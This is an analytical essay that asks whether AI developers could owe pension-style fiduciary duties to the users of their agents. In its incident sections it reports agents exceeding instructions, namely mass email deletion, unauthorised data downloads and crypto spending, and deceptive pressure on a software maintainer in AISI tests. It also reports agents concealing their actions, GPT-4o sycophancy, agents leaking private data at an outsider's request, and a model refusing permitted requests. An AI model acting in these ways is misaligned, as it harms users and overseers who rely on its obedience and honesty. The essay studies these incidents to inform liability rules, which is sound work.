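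The employees also said that Putnam treated its own plan worse than its customers' plans. For one class of shares, Putnam paid up to 0.25 percent of the money invested toward other plans' costs, while it paid record-keeping costs of 0.03 percent for its own employees' plan. The gap could reach $220 a year on a $100,000 account, though Putnam said it paid for other services too. The trial court thought that Putnam's contributions to employees' accounts more than made up for any difference. The First Circuit disagreed, because Putnam made those contributions as an employer paying its staff and could not use them to offset what it took as a fiduciary.

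The employees' expert compared Putnam's funds with Vanguard index funds and calculated a shortfall of about $45.6 million, of which $31.7 million came from higher fees. The First Circuit held that such a comparison could prove a loss. Once employees had shown a breach and a loss, Putnam would have to prove that the breach had not caused the loss. Judge Kayatta wrote that it made little sense to have employees guess what a prudent committee would have done, "only to be told 'guess again.'" The court sent the imprudence claim back to the trial court without finding that Putnam had violated ERISA.

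The employees lost their claim of disloyalty, which required proof that Putnam had acted from a disloyal motive. American Century, another fund company, won in 2019 even though its plan offered only affiliated funds. The judge found that the company truly believed in the funds' quality and thought employees would benefit from knowing the funds and the people who managed them, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Century Beats 401(k) Class Action After Trial* (2019).

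Natixis, an investment manager, won a trial in June 2025 mainly because of how its committee worked. As October Three explains, the plan offered 19 actively managed core funds, 14 of them Natixis's own. But an outside consultant reported on every fund, an independent lawyer attended each meeting, and the committee kept a watch list of weak funds. The default target-date fund and the core index funds came from other companies. The court found one lapse: the committee took more than two years to remove a fund it had voted to drop. But the employees had not proved that the delay cost them anything.

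Employees still bring these cases. In September 2026, workers in a Chicago class action accused Principal Financial Group of filling its employees' plan almost exclusively with its own costly funds (Romero, 2026, *Workers allege Principal Financial ran $4.59B 401(k) as a fee machine*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A company can therefore owe a fiduciary duty while offering its own products, which weakens the argument that a developer could never be a fiduciary. But many developers would easily pass a test of motive, since people who build a model tend to believe in it. The Natixis test is harder to pass because it depends on whether the committee obtained independent advice and acted on it.

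In a 2006 opinion, the Department of Labor described a small fund group's plan to handle the conflict another way. The group would fill the menu with unrelated companies' funds and offer its own only through a brokerage account with a $75 annual fee. Similarly, an AI company could have its agent compare all hotels on equal terms and favor a partner only when the user asked for one.

But PTE 77-3 covers a company's own employees, and most people who use AI agents are customers. Fund companies that act as fiduciaries for their customers' plans rely on a different exemption, PTE 77-4, which requires a second fiduciary, independent of the fund company, to approve the investment after receiving details of the fees. An employer buying an assistant for its staff could be that second fiduciary, but someone who subscribes to an agent at home has no one in that role.

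### What counts as the menu

Default settings probably matter more than the list of models, though the list looks the most like a 401(k) menu. The choice between a fast model and a slower, more careful one seldom determines whether a user overpays for a hotel. For users who never change the settings, the company decides whether the agent asks before spending money, much as a committee chooses the default fund.

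The best counterpart to a pension plan's menu of funds is the set of services the agent can use, such as booking sites, shops and banks. Companies connect agents to these services through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in 2024. A company that approves each connection can investigate the service beforehand and remove it later, as a plan committee does with a fund.

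The options the agent shows a user are harder to treat as a menu. The agent may put together a list of three hotels in seconds, so no committee could review the list in advance. The company can review only how the agent finds and ranks hotels. A 401(k) participant can read the whole menu, but as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, a user may never see the options an agent rejected.

An agent with a web browser can reach almost any shop, so it resembles a brokerage window more than a menu. On that view, an AI company would be responsible for the agent's reliability and charges, as fiduciaries are for a window's quality, but would not have to inspect every hotel on the web. An agent that could book only partner hotels should not be treated as a brokerage window, for the same reason that a platform selling only Fidelity's funds was not a true one in *Moitoso*.

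The comparison with a brokerage window has a serious weakness, however, because a broker buys the stock that the participant names, while an AI agent receives a goal and chooses what to buy, such as which hotel to book. In that respect, the agent is closer to an investment manager who makes the decision for the participant. The range of things an agent can buy is a good reason not to make the company vet each one, but it does not excuse the company from responsibility for how the agent chooses.

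### When design is exempt

If a statute on AI copied ERISA's exemption for settlor functions, such as designing a plan, developers would argue that training a model and designing a product are settlor functions too. The exemption could then cover the choices that matter most to users: what the agent learns to prefer, which businesses pay the company commissions, which services the agent can use, and when it asks for approval.

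The exemption does less harm in pension law because someone has to run the plan after the employer designs it, and that person owes the duties. An AI agent's design can take effect without any such person. If training has made a model favor partner hotels, no committee has to decide later whether favoring them is prudent. The developer can test and retrain the model, but it would probably call that design too.

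The Labor Department's reason for the exemption, that employers offer plans voluntarily, is also weaker for AI. Developers offer agents voluntarily too, but they sell them, so a duty is less likely to make a developer abandon a profitable product than to make an employer drop an optional benefit.

A statute would therefore have to make a company a fiduciary to the extent that the company determines how an agent chooses on a user's behalf, whether through training, written instructions or deals with other businesses. The statute could leave the company free to decide whether to offer an agent, what to charge, which kinds of tasks the agent performs and when to withdraw it.

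Developers could reasonably object that almost everything in training affects how an agent chooses. That would make the definition broad, but a duty of prudence concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer would not be liable for every bad choice its agent made. Some cases would still be hard to classify. If an agent searches only one booking site, the developer could call that a limit on the product, while a user could call it steering. It would help to know whether the site pays the developer and whether the developer told users about the limit.

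### An AI adviser inside a pension plan

ERISA already applies when an employer adds an AI adviser to its 401(k) plan. The employer has the same duties in choosing the provider as in choosing any other adviser, and the provider is a fiduciary if its paid advice meets the 1975 test. A chatbot that a worker consults every month meets the test's regularity requirement more easily than a salesperson who visits once. The test also requires a mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for workers' decisions. Telling workers not to rely on the chatbot would be a weak defense against this requirement if the employer had bought the service to give advice.

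The company that trained the underlying model is further from the plan and may not know that the plan exists. Yet section 408(g) of ERISA, which contains the exemption for advice from certified computer models, treats a person who develops or markets such a model as a fiduciary. The Labor Department's rules let one adviser choose to take on that status alone. Congress wrote the section in 2006 with purpose-built financial software in mind, so it is unclear whether the section would cover the developer of a general language model inside an advice tool. It is still a useful precedent for a statute that puts a fiduciary duty on developers.

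Certification would also be difficult, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days and an update from its developer might require a new certificate. A provider could avoid much of this problem by having conventional software calculate the portfolio and using the language model only to explain it.

McDermott's *AI in employer-sponsored group health plans*, a law firm's article about medical benefits, describes the Labor Department's guidance on AI as limited and indirect. In one bulletin, on family and medical leave, the department warned that mistakes made with AI were more likely to affect an entire workforce, but it has withdrawn that bulletin.

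The same risk exists in a pension plan. Suppose a chatbot wrongly steers 1,000 workers, each with $50,000, into a fund that costs half a percentage point more than an equivalent one. Each worker loses $250 a year, and together they lose $250,000. Because their losses share a cause, they might find it easier to sue as a group than did the workers in *Langbecker*, whose individual decisions the court wanted to examine.

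Without official rules, lawyers mostly advise employers to question their suppliers. National Law Review's *Harnessing AI Under ERISA* (2025) recommends that fiduciaries learn how a supplier builds and checks its models and negotiate a right to audit them. It warns that relying on a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect could breach the duty of prudence. McDermott expects the large companies that administer health plans to resist strict contract terms on AI. A consumer has even less power to negotiate than an employer does.

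### Who pays for the hotel

The Stanford brief gives the example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. Suppose a user asks such an agent for a room in Denver for four nights at no more than $250 a night. The agent books a partner hotel at $240 a night, although an equally good hotel nearby cost $200. The user has lost $160 over the four nights.

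| Which rule applies | Who bears the $160 |
|---|---|
| The employer that chose the assistant is the fiduciary | The user, unless the employer was careless in choosing or keeping the assistant |
| The deployer is the fiduciary | The deployer, if it told the agent to prefer partners or carelessly used a biased model; otherwise the user |
| The developer is the fiduciary, as a fund company is for its own plan | The developer, if it was disloyal or careless and cannot show that the user would have lost the money anyway |
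| The developer is the fiduciary, but design is exempt | The user |
| The agent counts as a brokerage window | The user, unless the company was careless about the quality of the agent itself |

If the trip was for work, the employer has lost its own $160. If the employee was booking a vacation and the employer had ignored reports of steering, the employer would owe the employee that money even though it earned nothing from the booking. The developer that took the commission would owe nothing as a fiduciary. Treating the employer as the fiduciary is the closest match to ERISA, but it gives a poor result in this case.

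Making only the deployer a fiduciary works well if the deployer wrote the instruction to prefer partners. But if the preference came from training and reasonable testing would not have revealed it, the user would have no claim against either company. Under Lange's division of control, the user could bring a claim against the developer.

A developer that offered the agent directly to users could defend the booking by showing that the hotels were not equal, for example, that only the $240 room came with free cancellation. If the developer had signed a commission agreement with the hotel and trained the agent to favor it, the user would have better evidence of motive than Putnam's employees had. The developer might also argue that the agent was free and worth more than $160 to the user. Putnam could not use its contributions as an offset because it had made them in its separate role as an employer.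 A developer has no such separate role, so a statute should specify whether providing a free service can excuse steering.

A rule like section 404(c) should not protect the company that steered the booking. The user chose Denver and the dates and so bears the $800, even if another week would have been cheaper. But the user's instruction allowed a $240 room without requiring one, so the extra $160 was not its "direct and necessary result". The pension regulation treats a stock purchase the same way when the participant picks the stock and the fiduciary picks a forbidden seller. If the user had asked for the partner hotel by name, the user would bear the $160 as well.

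## Do users control and understand their agents well enough to bear the loss?

Users can fairly bear losses when an agent did what they told it to do. The case for making them bear the loss is weaker when the agent made the harmful choice itself, and weaker still when the user had forbidden it. Poor understanding is a less convincing reason to spare users than lack of control, because many pension savers understand little about their investments and still bear the losses.

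Under section 404(c), a worker must have had a real chance to give instructions, enough information, a broad range of alternatives and control that was in fact independent. No statute applies these conditions to AI agents, but they are a useful test of whether a loss should count as the user's own.

### Following, filling in and departing

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to Chicago on Friday for under $400. The agent can do what the user asked, fill in something the user left open, or depart from the instruction.

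| What the agent does | What goes wrong | Could the loss count as the user's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction and books a Friday flight for $380 | The meeting was on Thursday | Yes |
| Fills a gap by choosing a common nonrefundable fare | The user cancels the trip | Usually |
| Fills a gap by choosing a 20-minute connection | The user misses the second flight | No, if a competent person would have avoided it |
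| Departs from the instruction and books a $600 flight | The user pays $200 over the limit | No |

Gaps are the hardest to classify. Cheong and colleagues explain that under ordinary agency law, people who appoint a human agent bear the consequences of whatever the agent does within its authority, including mistakes and judgment calls they would not have made themselves. Under that rule, the user would bear the loss from every gap. But a careless human agent must compensate the client, and AI companies try to rule out such compensation in their terms of service.

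The pension regulation makes a better distinction in its example of a bank's stock fund, where the worker bears losses from a fall in the market but not from the bank's imprudent stock picks. Similarly, a user who says nothing about refunds accepts the ordinary risks of a cheap ticket, but not a connection that hardly anyone could make.

If the answer in the table is "no", the company would lose the defense that the user chose. As in *Jenkins*, losing that defense would not by itself make the company liable, because it does not establish that the company breached a duty.

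### When agents exceed their instructions

In February 2026, an agent clearly departed from the instructions of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked the agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200, according to TechBriefly (2026). Screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026) show Yue ordering the agent to stop. That did not work from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer the agent was on.

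Goldman (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". That puts too much of the blame on Yue, who gave a clear instruction, tested the agent first and tried to intervene. Under the pension regulation, someone must be obliged to follow the worker's instructions, and relief from liability stops during a blackout, when workers cannot move their money. A user who cannot stop an agent is in a similar position and isn't choosing to let it continue.

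OpenClaw complicates the question of who else should pay. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its designers built it without safety guardrails, and Yue ran it on a personal computer. Someone who installs such a program takes a risk that a subscriber to a finished product may not, as a worker does by leaving the plan's menu for a brokerage window. But even a worker who chooses a terrible stock through the window can expect the broker to buy only what they ordered.

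OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model under test bought something with funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical.

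OpenAI found the June payment only in September, even though it had the model's logs and specialists to read them. It would be unreasonable to expect a customer to notice something similar sooner. Advance testing also misses some problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed.

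A July 2026 case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to classify. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations without AISI's approval. They took 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Stanford brief gives the figure as 19 of 122 test cases, which nearly doubles the share of runs affected, from about 8 percent to 16 percent.

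In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm. The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended.

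AISI had also never told the agents not to deceive people, so strictly speaking they were filling a gap in their instructions rather than disobeying an order. This shows why a user's silence cannot authorize every means to an end. A user who asks for a cheap flight should not have to add that the agent may not pay with a stranger's money. The way an agent fills a gap should count as the user's choice only if the user could reasonably have expected it.

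METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of these, the agent both overreached and deceived someone or concealed what it was doing. Users cannot correct an action they don't know about. A catalogue of incidents cannot show how common they are, though, and the OpenAI and AISI cases came from training or tests, not from customers' everyday use.

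### Whether approval amounts to control

The best figures on everyday use come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting.

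People gave up more of that control as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

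Anthropic plausibly interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But users interrupt when they notice a problem, or think they do, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the problems they miss. Oversight was also less common on complex tasks, where it is harder. In the customers' agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

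Most of these actions posed little risk, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

Users' approval of an agent's actions is weaker evidence of control than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

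They also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so real users might be more careful. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most requests for approval with an automated check. In a blog post about the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but asks for more independent evidence for the company's security claims. The study's finding about users is easier to believe than those claims.

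A worker who throws away the plan's fee chart still counts as having made an informed choice, so a company could argue that a user who approves a request without reading it has made one too. But a pension plan may ask for a few decisions a year, while a coding agent can ask for dozens or hundreds in a day. An approval given after fifty others is weak evidence of what the user wanted. If each approval released the company from liability, the company would also have a reason to ask more often.

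People review plans more closely than individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. A law could therefore treat approval of a clear plan as an exercise of control, but only over what the plan disclosed. Someone who approves "book the Friday flight, nonrefundable, $380" has chosen that fare, but not a $45 seat upgrade that the agent later adds.

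Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. At the end of October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

The new default may well protect users better than clicking to approve actions did. But users who leave it in place have not approved the agent's individual actions, so any "control" they have is the same legal fiction that pension law uses for workers who never pick a fund. Pension law allows this only with limits on the default investment and, generally, 30 days' notice. Anthropic announced the change to Claude Code a week ahead, with a notice in the product for people who had not set a default.

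### What users can see

Pension plans must give workers a chart of past returns and fees. A comparable chart for an agent might show how often it finishes a given type of task, how often it exceeds a spending limit, and which shops pay its maker. Users now have to judge most of this from their own experience. Cheong and colleagues point out that users can neither see nor change the model's training, the company's hidden instructions, or the filters that shape what an agent does.

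Those hidden instructions can greatly change a model's advice. According to Cheong and colleagues, models in Addison Wu's experiment not only favored sponsored products but also promoted payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest, when instructed to. They did this by leaving out information, framing comparisons unfairly and choosing which options to mention, without lying outright.

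A shopper who checked every sentence for accuracy might therefore find nothing wrong. If an agent recommends $90 headphones, correctly describes their sound and battery life, and leaves out an equivalent pair at $70, the user can verify everything on the screen and still overpay by $20. The experiment tested what models recommend, so it does not show how many shoppers would notice. It shows that many models would follow such instructions, but not that companies give them to their shopping agents.

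Telling users about a sponsorship would help a little. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. They add that the FTC's endorsement guidelines, which require companies to disclose connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation, should in theory cover agents. It is unclear whether the FTC will enforce them when an agent buys something without showing the user a recommendation.

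An agent with a web browser easily passes the pension test for a range of alternatives if the test counts everything the agent could buy, but it may fail if the test counts only what the user sees. An agent that compares 200 hotels and recommends one gives the user no range. Three rooms from the same hotel group aren't much better, just as three similar funds would not satisfy the Labor Department.

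Users have a real range of choices about oversight. A Claude Code user can approve each action, let the automated check decide or turn the checks off, and these settings carry different risks, as funds do. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A programmer who picks that setting after a clear warning is a bit like the 63-year-old who moved everything into small-company stocks. If the agent then deletes a file that the user could have saved by refusing approval, the user has a weaker complaint than Yue, who had told the agent to wait.

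### When the agent shapes the choice

Under the pension regulation, a worker's choice is not independent if a fiduciary improperly influenced the worker or hid important facts. A plan committee can avoid most of this risk by saying nothing about what to buy. An agent can hardly do that, because suggesting options is part of its job. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed.

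The user who then picks one has made a decision, but from a list that the software wrote. Pension savers tend to spread their money over whatever options they are offered, which suggests that the list affects what people pick. If all such influence were improper, no one could give advice. The 39 percent of plans that users reject also suggests that programmers, at least, don't simply accept what the agent proposes.

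Agents can also try to persuade people without being told to, as one did with the software maintainer in AISI's exercise. That attempt failed, and the maintainer was an outsider. A company's customer may be easier to influence, since they came for help and may have told the agent a lot about their money or health.

In the simplest conflict of interest, where a worker buys property from a plan fiduciary, pension law treats the worker's choice as independent only if the price is fair. If the same rule applied to an agent that sells its company's own headphones for $90 when an equivalent pair costs $70, the company could not rely on the user's click as proof of an independent choice. A court would only have to compare prices, which is much easier than finding out whether the agent had changed the user's mind.

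The rule on hidden facts is less helpful, because it assumes that the fiduciary knows them. A model might pick up a preference for certain brands in training without anyone at the company knowing. The company would then have concealed nothing, so the user's choice could still count as independent under the pension rule. Whether the company should have found the preference is a separate question about its care.

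The regulation also denies relief to a fiduciary that accepts instructions from someone it knows to be legally incompetent. This seldom comes up in a workplace plan, but Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to someone's messages, finances and health records could infer cognitive decline that the person never disclosed. If an agent describes a user as increasingly confused in its notes but keeps buying what the user asks for, a court would have to decide whether the company "knew" the user was incompetent. Counting such notes as knowledge would protect vulnerable people, but would also give companies a reason to stop their agents from recording signs of decline.

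Sometimes an agent follows instructions from someone other than its user. Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents released 124 emails containing private information, such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request but complied anyway. The owners exercised no control over these disclosures, and it would make no sense to say they chose the loss.

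### Savers do not understand much either

Someone defending AI companies could fairly reply that pension law never required savers to understand much. It requires that they have the opportunity to be informed, and those who misread a prospectus or overpay for an index fund still bear the loss. If that is acceptable for a worker's life savings, it is hard to see why someone who misunderstood a shopping agent should get $20 back.

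This is a strong argument about understanding, but it does not address control. A saver who knows nothing about bonds can still order $10,000 of a bond fund and get it, and can complain if the record keeper buys something else. A user may know exactly what they want from an agent and still not get it. Yue knows far more about AI than most savers know about investing, and the emails were still lost.

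The argument is stronger for business users, who often know more about the task than the developer does. A developer cannot know, for example, that renaming a certain file will break one customer's accounting system. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. When Claude Code users interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent).

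Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer records more than five years old, and forgets that a contract requires it to keep some of them for seven. The agent follows the instruction, and replacing the records costs $30,000. The company knew about the contract and the developer did not, so the company should bear that loss. If the agent also deletes last year's records, the company's knowledge of the contract is not a reason for it to bear that further loss, because it never asked the agent to delete those records.

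Some gaps lie between these two. If the company asks the agent to delete "old" records, a careful assistant would ask what "old" means, and agents can do this too. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 13 percent of its stops were to clear up vague or incomplete requests. It would be reasonable for the customer to bear a loss that happened because the agent lacked a fact only the customer knew, and for the developer to be liable when the agent guessed at an obviously unclear instruction.

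But if developers had to pay for every wrong guess, their agents would probably ask about everything, and the tester study suggests that people who face too many questions stop reading them. Agents might also refuse work they had permission to do. When Greenwood put GPT-4o mini under a contract of fiduciary duties, the model passed the overall assessment in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios, and its failures included refusing requests the user had authorized.

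Greenwood's test used a written file in which the user sets spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and the actions that need confirmation. Such a file seems a better basis for shifting losses to the user than a long series of approvals, because the user can write the limits once, when they have time to think. If the file caps purchases at $400 and the agent spends $380 on a flight the user asked for, the user has little reason to complain about the price. If the agent spends $600, the file is good evidence that the user did not choose to spend the extra $200.

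## What would a duty to select and monitor require of a developer?

A developer with the duties of a 401(k) committee would have to test an agent before release, keep checking how it behaves, and fix or withdraw it within a reasonable time if it proved unsafe or disloyal. A record of spending limits helps to show which losses the user is responsible for, but not whether the developer was careful.

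| Stage | 401(k) committee | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before offering an option | Compares funds and records its reasons | Tests the model, its default settings and the services it connects to, and records why it released them |
| While the option is on offer | Reviews each fund regularly | Reviews logs and complaints, and tests again after each update |
| When the option turns out badly | Removes the fund within a reasonable time | Reverses the update, changes the default or disconnects the service |

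Courts judge prudence by conduct rather than by results, so a developer's records matter as much as its tests. They should show which risks the developer knew about, how it tested for them, and why it overruled anyone who objected.

A "reasonable time" would have to be much shorter for AI agents than for funds. Suppose an update makes a shopping agent overpay by $50 on one purchase in 10,000, and the agent makes a million purchases a day. Users would lose $5,000 a day, and if the company reviewed the agent only once a quarter, they could lose $450,000 before the next review.

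Lange would hold a developer in breach if it could have detected a pattern of harm and did not look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. If the developer argued that monitoring cost too much, outside reviewers would check its figures and could publish what they found. ERISA also treats a failure to review as a breach, though a fiduciary repays only the losses caused by that failure.

### An update that users liked

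OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a selection process that failed. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic; it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The update included training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same ratings, so it was a poor test of whether the model had become too eager to please.

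A careful company might reasonably have overruled a few vague doubts, but OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before release is harder to excuse. It had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. The failure to test would be good evidence of imprudence, as it would be for a committee that knew a fund had a particular risk and never checked it.

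OpenAI did better at monitoring. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But that version was still sycophantic, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima.

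OpenAI had not announced this update in advance. It later made sensible but voluntary commitments to announce even subtle updates and to block future releases over behavior problems, even when user trials went well.

### A model that users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Business customers could keep using it in customized assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a longer transition was evidently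 possible.

Some users lost a good deal when the model was removed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the August protest, about 27 percent of which expressed an attachment to the model. Other users had built their work around it, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent. These posts came from 6,270 accounts that had chosen to use a protest hashtag, so they don't show what most users wanted.

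Users' affection is also weak evidence of quality when a product is good at winning it, as an AI model can be and an index fund can't. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal.

A prudent provider's obligations depend on why it thinks the popular option is worse. If the model is merely older or less capable, users' preferences should count for a lot, because keeping it does little harm. The provider could still withdraw the model for business reasons, but Lange would require it to give users advance notice, its reasons, a reasonable transition period and, where possible, a copy of their history. Abrupt changes can themselves do harm. Lange cites a study of an AI companion app in which the share of users' posts about mental health rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update.

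If a model is hurting some of its users, its popularity cannot justify leaving it unchanged. A pension committee may not keep an imprudent fund just because workers like it, and the same rule makes sense for AI developers.

OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it was removing GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that company officials had said in internal meetings that they were removing it partly because they had trouble containing its potential for harm. If that was a reason, a duty of candor would have required OpenAI to tell users.

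The 0.1 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, so if one ChatGPT user in twenty had been paying, 0.1 percent of all users would have been 2 percent of those with the choice. According to To Vima, they also had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat, and a company can reduce the use of almost any option by making it hard to find.

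The evidence of harm is serious but incomplete. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breaks, including at least one who killed another person. A victims' group said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no worse than other models. One user credited the model with talking him out of suicide. A prudent provider would want to compare rates of harm across models, which OpenAI could estimate far better than anyone outside the company.

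In October 2025, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o had harmed some users, but that paying adults could keep it for the time being. As a partial remedy, OpenAI had by then begun to send sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a different model regardless of which one the user had selected. It had set out this plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. This was probably the most defensible course, since it affected only the dangerous conversations, but many users resented it. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, according to a company statement quoted by Willison, though an on-screen notice would have been more candid.

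### What to compare an agent with

*Anderson v. Intel* depends on which funds make a fair comparison, and a court would need a fair comparison for agents too. The developer's own previous version is the obvious benchmark for an update, since the company can usually go back to it. A rival's agent could also serve as a benchmark if it does the same work at a similar price. For commissions, the comparison is as easy as for share classes, because a court can look up what another shop charged for the same product.

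The share of tasks an agent completes is a poor benchmark by itself, because a developer that relies on it may choose the agent that costs users more. Suppose that out of 100 bookings, one agent completes 90 correctly, leaves 6 unfinished and overspends on 4. Another completes 80, leaves 19 unfinished and overspends on 1. If an unfinished booking costs the user $5 in lost time and the average overspend is $60, the first agent costs users $270 and the second $155.

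There is no agreed benchmark for advice or companionship. User ratings are an obvious candidate, but they are what misled OpenAI in April 2025.

### Testing for loyalty

*Loyal Agent Evals* (April 2026) tries to measure directly whether an agent behaves like a fiduciary. Greenwood put GPT-4o mini under a contract of fiduciary duties, and the model answered 40 requests from consumers and seven from businesses. In one request, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent's provider earns a 3 percent commission on one brand. To pass, the agent must either disclose the commission and keep it from affecting the recommendation, or leave out the products that pay it.

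Seven rule-based scoring programs checked for specific behavior, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each answer matched what a loyal agent should have done.

GPT-4o mini passed all seven business scenarios, and Greenwood classifies its seven failures on the consumer scenarios as excessive refusals. The model would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it treated the user's list of approved shops as a list of everything it could discuss. One failure is debatable, since a careful human assistant might also have refused to produce a credit report on another person.

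The good results are less impressive when examined in detail. Only three scenarios included a conflict of interest to assess, so the perfect score on that check is based on three answers. The perfect score on confirmation includes requests like the one about the Honda, where there was no purchase to confirm. Another answer about televisions passed with half marks although it did not clearly disclose the agent's commercial ties.

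Greenwood reports many of these limits and says the results do not certify any agent as loyal. The tests cover single written answers, so they can't show whether an agent stays loyal through a long conversation or when someone tries to trick it. Newer models may also refuse less.

### Could someone certify an agent?

Under section 408(g), an independent expert must recertify an investment model whenever a change could affect its compliance. AI models change too often for this rule to work unchanged. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If certification took three months, each certificate would arrive after the next update.

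Certifying the developer's testing process would be more practical. The developer would run an approved set of tests on every update, and an outside auditor would check the process each year. The auditor would run its own tests as part of that check, because a developer can learn to pass a fixed set without becoming more careful.

Greenwood's project had two problems that a certifier would have to solve. Greenwood could not select a specific dated version of the OpenAI models for the April run, so a certificate based on such a run might not apply to the version customers were using. And the model that judged the answers came from the same company as the model under test. If AI certification copied section 408(g)'s rule on the expert's independence, the rule should probably cover the expert's software too.

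Certification would not catch a fault that nobody had thought to test for. But an outside expert in April 2025 might have asked why OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when its own rules discouraged it.

### What loyalty would rule out

A developer has to earn money, and a duty of loyalty need not stop it from charging users a clear price. But the duty should stop the developer from earning money in ways that make the agent serve users worse.

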